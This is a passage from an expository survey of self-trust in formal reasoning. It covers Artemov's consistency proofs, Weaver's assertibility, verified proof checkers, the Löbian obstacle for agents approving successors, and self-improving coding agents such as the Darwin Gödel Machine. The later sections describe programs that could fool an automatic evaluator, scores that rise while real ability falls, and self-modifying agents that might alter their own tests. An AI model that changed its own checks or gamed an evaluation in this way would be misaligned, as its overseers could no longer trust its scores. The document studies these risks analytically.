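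Sergei Artemov thinks that going case by case is enough. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he treats consistency as an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction, 1 is not the code of one, and so on. To prove the series, one needs a procedure that takes any number and produces a proof of the statement about it, and a single proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls this pair a selector proof and points out that mathematicians use such proofs all the time. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they explain how to calculate the coefficients for any given pair and how to prove that the result equals the product.

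Artemov's procedure for consistency takes a derivation D in Peano arithmetic and does the following:

1. It works out how complex the sentences in D are.
2. It writes down a definition of truth for sentences up to that complexity. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences at once, but it can for those below any fixed limit.
3. It proves that every line of D is true by this definition, because the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths.
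4. It proves that "0 = 1" is not true by this definition, and concludes that it is not a line of D.

Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure works for every derivation. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) concludes that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency and that logicians have misread Gödel's theorem for nearly a century.

According to Artemov, the sentence that Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than consistency. The sentence states that no number *x* is the code of a proof of a contradiction. The axioms of Peano arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in "non-standard" structures that contain additional, infinitely large numbers. In some of these structures, one of the infinite numbers meets the definition of a code for a proof of a contradiction. That number doesn't encode an actual proof, since actual proofs are finite. So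 Artemov thinks that Peano arithmetic's inability to rule out such numbers is irrelevant to whether it is consistent.

Critics reply that Peano arithmetic has proved only that, for every number, *there is a proof* that the number does not encode a contradiction. To conclude that no number does, one has to trust those proofs, which is what was in question. Peano arithmetic can take this last step for any particular number, by carrying out the proof for that number, but not for all numbers at once.

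Richard Kimberly Heck raised another difficulty in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Suppose we require only that a system have a proof, for each number, that the number doesn't encode a contradiction. Even an inconsistent system, such as Peano arithmetic with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom, meets this requirement, and a fairly weak system can prove that it does. If a number doesn't encode a contradiction, the system can prove this by calculation. If the number does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number doesn't encode a contradiction.

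Artemov replied that he had considered this notion and rejected it. He thinks a proof of consistency needs a convincing mathematical argument as well as a formal version of it, and that Heck's trick is not such an argument. He adds in the 2026 paper that Gödel's defenders need the same kind of judgment. Peano arithmetic can prove that it meets a contrived version of consistency, due to Barkley Rosser, but logicians dismiss this version because it doesn't capture what consistency means and many inconsistent systems meet it too. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) makes Artemov's distinction more precise. A proper procedure checks which axioms the derivation uses and relies on a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner shows that such procedures also exist for standard set theory and many other systems.

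This answers Heck, but the formal theorem has the same form whether the procedure is Artemov's or the trivial one, so it cannot by itself give anyone confidence in the system. That confidence has to come from the informal argument, which relies on the axioms being true.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) takes no side in the dispute, but one of its results helps to show how much a selector proof establishes. A system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when T can prove "if T is consistent, so is W". This is trivial when T and W are the same system. But if W is Peano arithmetic together with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then T can't be Peano arithmetic, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that W is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Gadsby notes that selector proofs obtained from this result would not satisfy Artemov's demand for a real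 argument. Still, the result shows that the formal part of a selector proof never establishes more than what follows from assuming that T is consistent.

Artemov also claims to have vindicated Hilbert's hopes for consistency proofs. But Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, suggests that Hilbert cared less about consistency for its own sake than about whether the general statements a system proves are true. Gödel's version of consistency guarantees this for statements that a calculation could refute if they were false, because the system could verify the counterexample and would then contradict itself. Someone who wants to rely on all such theorems needs a general guarantee, which a separate certificate for each derivation doesn't provide.

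Artemov thinks that his result removes a supposed barrier to artificial intelligence that verifies itself. It does show that a program based on Peano arithmetic can certify that any derivation it is given doesn't end in "0 = 1", but the program could already check this by reading the derivation's last line.

### Assertible sentences

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, replaces the claim that theorems are true with the claim that they are "assertible". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver adds this word to Peano arithmetic or a similar system, with axioms such as these:

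- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A is assertible and "if A, then B" is assertible, then B is assertible.
- If every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement.

A final axiom states that all the others are assertible. Each inference leads from assertible sentences to an assertible sentence, so every line of a proof is assertible, including the theorem at the end. The new system proves this about all its own theorems in a single statement.

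The system can even prove that its own consistency is assertible, using the trivial argument that Heck used against Artemov. For each number, the system has a proof that the number does not encode a contradiction, so each of these statements is assertible. By the third axiom above, the general statement that no number encodes a contradiction is assertible too. This step from all the cases to the general statement isn't available for provability.

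None of this violates Löb's theorem, because the system can't infer A from "A is assertible." Weaver shows that allowing this inference would lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible." If L is true, then by the first axiom it is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. But if assertible sentences were always true, L, being false, could not be assertible, which would make L true. The system also leaves out the assumption that every sentence either is or isn't assertible, since that would cause a similar problem.

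But "assertible" may then mean very little. If the original system is consistent, we can interpret the new word so that it applies to every sentence, including "0 = 1", and all the axioms will still hold. For example, the system that has "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" as an axiom is consistent, but once we add Weaver's axioms, it proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible. The certificates are therefore informative if the original system is sound, but the system can't establish its own soundness.

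Weaver intends the system for artificial agents that act only on what they have proved. A designer could allow such an agent to act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. This would let the agent use its knowledge that a proof exists, but it would rely on the designer's judgment that assertible sentences are good enough to act on.

### Agents who don't always know what they know

Ahrenbach gives up a different assumption of Löb's argument, that the reasoner is always aware of its own beliefs. Ahrenbach proposes two logics for agents who can know something without knowing that they know it. These agents' knowledge is always true, they have no contradictory beliefs, and they believe something only if they consider it possible that they know it.

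The last condition is deliberately weak. If the agents believed something only when they also believed that they *knew* it, they would always believe that they had each of their beliefs, and Löb's argument would apply again. Ahrenbach thinks such agents would be overconfident anyway. A cautious person can believe that the shop is open without believing that they know it.

This picture of people is attractive and fits well with the arguments against the KK principle, but it is less suitable for proof systems. A system that has a proof can check that it has one, so it would be artificial to suppose that it didn't know this.

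A more serious problem comes from self-referential sentences such as "I do not know this sentence," which Ahrenbach wants the agents to be able to think about. That sentence leads to a contradiction if whatever an agent knows is true and agents know whatever they can prove, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep these two principles. Making the agents less aware of what they know does not help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on that awareness. Ahrenbach shows that one can't derive Löb's theorem in these logics as they stand, but adding such sentences would still make them inconsistent. Reducing self-awareness may be more useful for agents described only by their beliefs, since nobody expects beliefs always to be true.

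### Adding trust from outside

We can also add a system's soundness as a new assumption, without weakening anything. If we add Peano arithmetic's soundness schema to its axioms, we get a stronger system that proves the soundness claims Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. But the new system has more axioms, so its own soundness is a further claim, which by Löb's theorem it can't prove. We can add that claim too, but the resulting third system has the same limitation.

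Alan Turing studied such sequences in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. A sequence can continue past the finite stages if we combine all the axioms from those stages into one system and add a statement that this system is consistent or sound.

The combined system is another example of how little a case-by-case proof requires. Artemov discusses the version in which each stage adds an axiom stating that the previous stage is consistent. Any derivation in the combined system uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some finite stage, and the next stage has that stage's consistency as an axiom. The combined system can therefore certify each of its derivations, though it can't prove Gödel's sentence for itself.

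Turing found that just after the first infinite stage, one can prove every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P. The proof depends on how the infinite stage is defined. Defining one requires a rule that generates the finite stages before it, and many different rules generate the same stages. To prove a particular statement, Turing uses a rule that generates the normal sequence unless the statement has a counterexample, in which case it produces something illegitimate. The resulting system proves the statement, but to know that the rule is legitimate, one must already know that there is no counterexample, and so that the statement is true. The method therefore doesn't get around Gödel's theorem. The same limitation applies to Solomon Feferman's 1962 result that one can reach every truth of arithmetic by repeatedly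 adding a stronger form of the soundness schema.

A system can be proved consistent from outside by a system that doesn't include it. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent using very elementary arithmetic and one additional principle, a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. Gentzen's system and Peano arithmetic can each prove things that the other can't, so neither is stronger. Peano arithmetic can prove the additional principle for each shorter ordering of the same kind, but not for the full ordering. Someone who doubts induction for complicated formulas but finds the longer ordering clear could learn something from Gentzen's proof, though they would still have to accept a principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove.

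### Whether accepting a theory means trusting it

Feferman thought that people who accept a theory are already committed to its soundness, whether or not they have thought about it. On this view, adding the soundness schema only makes that commitment explicit. For example, it would be odd to accept all the axioms and rules of Peano arithmetic but claim to have no idea whether its theorems are true.

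Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive this from two principles. One is that if two theories have the same theorems, and a weak system can verify this by converting the proofs of each into proofs of the other, accepting them involves the same commitments. The other is that if a weak system can verify that every numerical instance of a general statement is an axiom of a theory, then whoever accepts the theory is committed to the general statement. The argument for Peano arithmetic and any sentence A goes like this:

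1. For each number *n*, Peano arithmetic proves "if *n* encodes a proof of A, then A". Either *n* does encode such a proof, in which case Peano arithmetic proves A, or it doesn't, and a calculation shows this.
2. Adding all these statements as axioms therefore gives a theory with the same theorems, so the commitments stay the same.
3. Every instance of "if *n* encodes a proof of A, then A" is now an axiom. So anyone who accepts the theory is committed to the general statement that if *any* number encodes a proof of A, then A.
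4. That is equivalent to "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A", which is the soundness schema's statement about A.

The two principles produce the soundness schema only together. The first would hold even if people were committed only to what their theory proves, and the second adds no theorems to theories with a suitably simple set of axioms. Together they produce the schema because the first lets us choose unusual axioms and the second then generalises from them.

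A critic could object that someone who accepts Peano arithmetic in the ordinary way never chose the unusual axioms, and may have accepted each instance because of a separate calculation. Such a person might reasonably ask why accepting the instances should commit them to the generalisation. Artemov's opponents ask much the same question when he goes from separate proofs about each derivation to the consistency of the whole system.

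In *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness*, Walter Dean (2015) objects that a person can have a principled reason to accept a theory without accepting that it is sound. A finitist, for example, accepts only reasoning about finite constructions. According to the philosopher William Tait, everything a finitist can prove is a theorem of a certain weak theory. But a finitist can't accept that the whole theory is sound without going beyond finitism. So a finitist could consistently accept every theorem, one at a time, and still refuse to accept that the theory is sound.

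Even if Feferman was right, being committed to a theory's soundness isn't a reason to believe that the theory is sound. Someone who accepts Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" would be just as committed. If they added the theory's soundness schema, they would get a contradiction at once, because the theory proves its own inconsistency. Adding the schema can therefore expose some unsound theories, but it can't show that a theory is sound, since the stronger system might contain a contradiction that nobody has found.

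### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are programs that verify that each step of a formal proof follows the rules. Mathematicians use them for long or difficult proofs, and engineers use them to verify hardware and software. Trusting a checker means trusting both that its rules are sound and that the program applies them correctly. Gödel's theorem limits what a checker's own logic can prove about the rules, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using that logic to prove that the program follows them.

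Every theorem in HOL Light has to pass through a central program, or kernel, of about 400 lines of code. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to verify a detailed model of this kernel in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). He avoided Gödel's limit in two ways. He used HOL Light's normal logic to prove the consistency of a weaker version without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects. To prove the consistency of the full logic, he added an axiom that provides a much larger universe of sets.

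This leaves several things to trust. Harrison's model left out the part of the kernel that handles new definitions, and it was a description of the program, not the code that ran. The proof for the full logic also depends on the additional axiom. HOL Light itself checked the proof, so a fault in the kernel could have led it to accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. An accidental fault would probably not affect exactly the steps needed for this, but a check by another program would be more independent.

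The theorem prover Milawa, which Jared Davis developed for a 2009 dissertation, can replace its own proof checker. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only very detailed proofs, and a user can then write a more powerful one that accepts larger steps. Before Milawa switches to the new checker, the user has to prove that every statement it accepts has a proof the original would accept. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the user doesn't have to prove that the statements either checker accepts are true. After the switch, Milawa accepts the new checker's results without constructing the longer proofs. It never proves that this is safe, because Davis built the permission into the program.

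Magnus Myreen and Davis later supplied the justification from outside. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2014), they used HOL4, a checker with a stronger logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel of about 2,000 lines follows that logic. By combining this with an earlier proof about the machine code that runs the kernel, they proved that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on this verified code. One still has to trust HOL4, the mathematical description of how the processor behaves, and the physical computer.

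Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light with a similar guarantee down to the machine code. They also did their proof in HOL4. But HOL4 has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so it can't prove outright that this logic is sound, and the proof has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists.

Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean's own language. Lean's standard checker, the kernel, is a separate program written in C++. Carneiro's checker verified Lean's whole main library of mathematics and took only 20% to 50% longer than the kernel. Having a second checker helps catch programming errors, because the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both programs. It helps much less with errors in the rules, because both programs implement the same ones.

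People need these results to decide how far to trust a checker, but the checker works without them. It compares each step with its rules and doesn't test whether the rules are sound. HOL Light had been checking proofs for about ten years when Harrison published his verification, and it would have accepted the same proofs without his work.

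## Agents that must rely on their successors

A proof checker only accepts or rejects proofs, but an agent also has to act. Some actions, such as building a more capable program or rewriting its own code, leave later decisions to a successor. Milawa could switch to a new checker because Davis had built in permission for the switch. An agent that had to justify the switch by its own reasoning would need to trust reasoning like its own, and Löb's theorem can then stop it from acting at all.

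### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent has a goal and reasons in a formal system that includes arithmetic and some facts about its surroundings. It acts only after proving that the action will achieve the goal.

Suppose the agent could build a successor with the same goal, the same system and the same rule. If the agent's reasoning is good enough to act on, the successor's should be too. But the agent first has to prove that building the successor will achieve the goal, and it would have to argue like this:

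1. If I build the successor, it will act.
2. It acts only if the system proves that its action will achieve the goal.
3. So the system proves that the successor's action will achieve the goal.
4. So the successor's action will achieve the goal.

Step 4 follows from step 3 only if what the system proves about actions and the goal is true. That assumption is part of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove "if the system proves that this action will achieve the goal, then the action will achieve the goal" only for actions that it can already prove will achieve the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

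The agent could avoid the obstacle if it knew exactly what the successor would do and could prove for itself that this would work. But a successor is supposed to find actions that the agent hasn't thought of, so there would then be little point in building one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor whose actions it can't predict. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that approves successors built on the same principles as itself is called "tiling", because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

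The agent can complete the argument if its successor uses a weaker system. For example, an agent that uses Peano arithmetic plus Peano arithmetic's soundness schema can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. But that successor can't approve another one like itself. If the first agent's system has ten layers of added soundness schemas, it can have ten generations of successors, the last of which uses Peano arithmetic alone. Starting from one of Turing's infinite stages doesn't help much, because the agent has to choose a finite stage for its successor, and if it chooses the millionth, only a million generations are left. Each generation's system is weaker than the one before, which is a problem for a program that is meant to improve itself.

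Yudkowsky and Herreshoff note that the agent's position is odd. The agent would check and accept any proof the successor could find that some action would work, yet it can't endorse the policy of accepting such proofs.

### Acting on the fact that a proof exists

Weaver describes four simpler puzzles, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A.

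In one puzzle, the machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant follows the system's rules, so it knows that A is provable. But it can't infer A from "A is provable". It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that every line will pass.

The machine can get into the same position without an assistant. It might find a short proof that A is provable, and even a method for writing out the proof of A, even though the proof of A is too long for any computer to write.

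Both puzzles disappear if the designer changes the rule for action so that whenever a statement A permits an action, "A is provable" permits it too. The machine still can't prove that its system is sound, but it no longer needs to.

This change doesn't help if the action depends on a general statement, such as "every number has property P", and the machine has proved only that for each number there is a proof that it has P. The new rule lets the machine act if there is a single proof that every number has P, but each number might need its own proof. In Heck's example, P is the property of not encoding a contradiction. The machine can prove that there is a proof for each number, but if its system is consistent, it will never prove the general statement.

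The change also fails for some either-or claims. Suppose the machine proves that a very long calculation will end in 0 or 1, that A is true if it ends in 0, and that A is provable if it ends in 1. It has then proved "A is true or A is provable". Either half alone would permit the action, but the machine can't determine which half holds without doing the calculation.

Telling the machine to ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur would solve all four puzzles, but it would also turn some truths into falsehoods. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it is provable that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it is provable that 0 = 1. Without those words, the sentence becomes "If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the false claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

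Weaver's rule works better. It says that "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits, and it lets the machine act in all four puzzles. If each number can be proved to have P, then "every number has P" is assertible. Similarly, if A is either true or provable, then A is assertible.

The machine learns nothing about its own soundness from any of these changes. With the same evidence and ability to prove things, it can act under one rule but not under another. So whether an agent needs to know that it is reliable depends partly on its rule for action.

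The more generous rules do need the system to be sound. Suppose a machine uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Under the original rule, it would act on some false sentences, but never on "0 = 1". If it could also act on "A is provable", it could do anything, because it proves that every sentence is provable. Whoever chooses such a rule should therefore first have good reason to think that the system is sound, but this can be the designer rather than the machine.

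### Delegating action

None of this solves the original problem of the successor, because there the agent has to approve in advance every action the successor might take, not just accept a report about one sentence. Weaver suggests allowing the successor only to think, which would make it a theorem-proving assistant again. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its code.

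If a designer permits an agent to build any successor that follows the same rule, the agent's goal may never be achieved. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button at some point. The agent could build a successor instead of pressing the button, the successor could do the same, and so on forever, with every agent following the rule and nobody pressing the button. Yudkowsky described a closely related failure in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. So an agent that can't give its successors blanket approval may be avoiding a real mistake.

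Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways for an endless line of agents to approve one another without any agent's proving power falling below a fixed level. In one of these, parametric polymorphism, all the agents use the same system, which includes an unspecified whole number κ (kappa). In place of the soundness schema, the system has a weaker principle: if κ is more than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. An agent can therefore rely on what its successor proves, after lowering κ by one.

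This principle is safe to add to Peano arithmetic. When κ is 0, it adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. If everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, then the principle is true when κ is 6, so everything the system proves is also true when κ is 6. The same reasoning covers every whole number. However, an agent never gets an unconditional guarantee from its successor, only one that depends on κ being large enough. The agent can't even prove that κ is more than 0, because everything it proves must also be true when κ is 0.

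Weaver's own solution shows the cost more clearly. He gives each agent in the line its own number, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with each number one more than the next. An agent may act if it proves that its action will make "the goal is achieved" assertible as many times over as its number. ("Assertible twice over" means that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible.) The argument for building a successor then goes like this:

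1. If the successor acts, it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over.
2. Whatever the system proves is assertible.
3. So the goal is assertible κ₂ + 1 times over.
4. κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, so the agent may build the successor.

In a line of a hundred agents, κ₁ could be 100, κ₂ could be 99, and so on. No whole numbers work for an endless line, because whole numbers can't decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any one proof uses only finitely many of these numbers. But it is much less clear what an agent in an endless line has established about its goal. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a more standard solution in its present form.

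### Agents that weigh probabilities

Few real agents wait for a proof that an action will work. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent maximises expected utility, meaning it chooses the action whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Such an agent could build a successor that it expects to make occasional mistakes if the alternatives look worse.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but did not show that any probabilistic agent is tiling. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch some first results in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They count an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

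Many expected-utility maximisers would fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict your behaviour perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $10. An agent that always does what looks best given what it has learned would refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself.

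Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays the $10.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every situation it might face. If its results depend only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same value. Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. The agent settles everything in one huge calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust, and no realistic agent could do such a calculation.

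In a more realistic version, the agent chooses each action separately, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It will press red if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other turn. An agent like this might do better by modifying itself to always press green.

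To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would take. They then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they say this result explains very little, because the agent's self-trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

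In another theorem they try to get the same result from the way the agent reasons about its decisions. The agent knows that it will follow the updateless rule later, but not what it will choose. It can either force a particular later choice now or leave the choice open. The proof compares the two:

1. Forcing a choice can't be worth more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later one.
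2. The agent expects that if its later choice is part of the best combination, the result will be at least as good as the value it assigns to that combination.
3. The agent is sure that the choice its rule will recommend later is part of the best combination.
4. So it expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice open.

The theorem also assumes that each self-modification fixes only one choice and doesn't lead to further self-modifications. Demski and colleagues think this restriction could be relaxed. They are more worried about step 2, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent with limited time to think would not normally know this. The theorem therefore still relies on a favourable belief about the agent's own future decisions, though a more specific one than before.

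A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption behind step 2. If the agent underestimates how well it will do, the appeal of self-modification grows by at most the size of the error. An agent that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results can reduce its average error towards zero. This requires further assumptions, including that the agent's action in one situation tells it nothing about its action in another. The follow-up proposes avoiding that assumption by either settling for less than the best possible policy or requiring the agent to explore.

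A low average error may not be enough here. The average can approach zero even with occasional large errors, and an agent might make a permanent change to itself during one of them. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent also can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it won't have seen all the consequences after any finite time.

Others have also accepted less than full self-verification. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, mentions a limited result for agents that use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that self-improving systems seek only approximate trust in their successors, over a limited period.

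### Proving that a change is an improvement

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. If a change would leave later decisions to a new proof searcher, the machine could face the Löbian obstacle.

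It would also miss many good changes because they have no proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a simple case in which a program is good if it eventually outputs 1 and bad otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than an old one, the machine has to prove that the old one never outputs 1, which may mean proving that it runs forever. A computer can list everything that a formal system proves, but no computer can list exactly the programs that never output 1. So if the system is sound, infinitely many real improvements have no proof. If only finitely many were missing, a computer could add them and complete the list, which is impossible.

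In practice, people can rarely prove whether a change to an AI system will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a new testing tool to a program that writes code. Even a tool that sounds helpful might confuse the program if it was designed for a different setup. They therefore built a system that tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

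### Testing changes instead

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. The system repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
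2. The chosen agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting agent on coding tasks.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can solve problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other, and tried the best SWE-bench agent with a different language model.

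| Benchmark used to develop the agent | Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

These agents improved without proving anything about themselves. They also didn't have to trust their successors in the way that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent does, because the archive keeps the old version in case a new one turns out worse. The archive also lets the search continue from an agent that looks worse than its predecessor. On SWE-bench, two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*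 (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that takes this further by using the performance of all an agent's descendants to guide the search.

But a test score is only an estimate. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent on the full benchmark, it scored 30.7%. A drop like this is expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. Most of the improvement was real, but it looked about 45% larger on the tests used for selection.

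A test can also miss a loss entirely. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs whose scores on a timed test rise while the programs get worse. Suppose there are ten tasks. The original program solves all of them, but always just after the time limit, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task within the limit, solves eight too late and fails the last one, so it scores 1 but solves only nine tasks. Each later version speeds up on one more task and fails one more. After five changes, the program scores 5 but can solve only five of the ten tasks.

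This can happen even if nobody is trying to cheat. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the problem, provided the slow solutions had enough time to finish.

A program that can predict how a test will judge it creates a different problem. Moser and colleagues show that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it has to judge all possible programs. For any such test, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then does badly if accepted and well if rejected. The test is in much the same position as Smullyan's visitor when the native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

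A time limit prevents this trick, because the program runs out of time before it can finish running the test on itself. The test can then be completely accurate about what programs do within the limit, but it doesn't cover what they do afterwards. The theorem also doesn't apply to human reviewers, though they make mistakes too.

A benchmark also can't reveal changes in qualities it doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that a change that improves an agent's coding score might also introduce a security flaw, and that such problems could get worse over successive generations. They relied on precautions as well as scores, running their agents in isolation with strict time limits and monitoring the changes. They found no harmful behaviour under these conditions.

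Coding tests especially suit a program that improves itself by writing code, because both require similar skills. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that most tasks don't have this overlap with self-improvement. A program that gets better at writing poetry may be no better at changing its own code. They therefore let their agents rewrite both the code that performs the task and the procedure that produces new versions. The agents improved about as much at coding as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did, and also got better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots.

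The agents could not change the tests, however. A program that could modify every part of itself could, in principle, change them too. Its scores might then rise either because it had improved or because it had made the tests easier, and it would need another test to find out which.

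## Self-trust in degrees of belief

A reasoner that can't prove a conclusion may still think it 90% likely. Philosophers call such a degree of confidence a credence, and they call a set of credences coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. For example, someone's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. Bayesians hold that a rational reasoner has coherent credences and changes them only by conditionalisation. Conditionalisation means that when the reasoner learns something, its new credence in any claim equals its earlier credence in that claim given what it has now learned.

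The laws of probability make it hard for a coherent reasoner to distrust itself, even when it should. This is almost the opposite of the problem for a reasoner that works by proof, which runs into difficulties if it trusts itself too much.

### Reflection and self-respect

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about one's future credences, which he named Reflection:

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

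Here P₀ is the reasoner's present credence, P₁ is its credence at some later time, and the bar means "given that". Suppose an engineer learns that tomorrow she will be 80% confident that a bridge is safe. Under Reflection, she should be 80% confident now. This makes sense if she expects to inspect the bridge first, but not if she expects to be drunk tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens would entrance him and so had no reason to defer to his later judgment.

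It seems much harder to reject the same principle for a single time:

P₀(q | P₀(q) = x) = x

The philosopher David Christensen calls this self-respect. It isn't a tautology. Someone who isn't sure how confident they are might think, "If I really am 95% confident that this plane will crash, that is just my fear of flying." They would then give a crash much less than a 95% probability on the supposition that they are 95% confident of it. But self-respect follows from coherence if the reasoner also has full knowledge of its own credences:

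1. The reasoner's credence in q is x, and it is certain of this.
2. Supposing something one is already certain of changes nothing.
3. So its credence in q, given that its credence in q is x, is still x.

For any other number, the supposition has probability zero, and the laws of probability don't determine what follows from it. A reasoner with good but imperfect self-knowledge comes close to self-respect.

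In the derivation of self-respect, the reasoner keeps its credence because being told what that credence is gives it no new information. Some philosophers object to self-respect because one's own belief in a claim is no better a reason to believe it than someone else's, but the derivation doesn't treat the reasoner's credence as a reason.

### Anti-experts

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or don't believe it and it is true. Nobody who is consistent and knows their own beliefs can believe that they are an anti-expert about a claim. If I believe that a bridge is safe and know that I believe it, then to think I am an anti-expert about its safety I would also have to believe that it is unsafe, which contradicts my first belief.

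The same thing happens with much milder self-doubt. Suppose a reasoner knows that its credence in q is 0.995. It would be confidently wrong if its credence in q were above 0.99 and q were false, or if its credence were below 0.01 and q were true. Since it knows its credence is 0.995, it can be confidently wrong only if q is false, which it gives a probability of 0.005. To raise that probability to 5%, it would have to lower its credence in q to 0.95, and then it would no longer be confident. So no coherent reasoner with full self-knowledge can have a credence above 0.99 in a claim and also think there is a 5% chance that it is confidently wrong about it.

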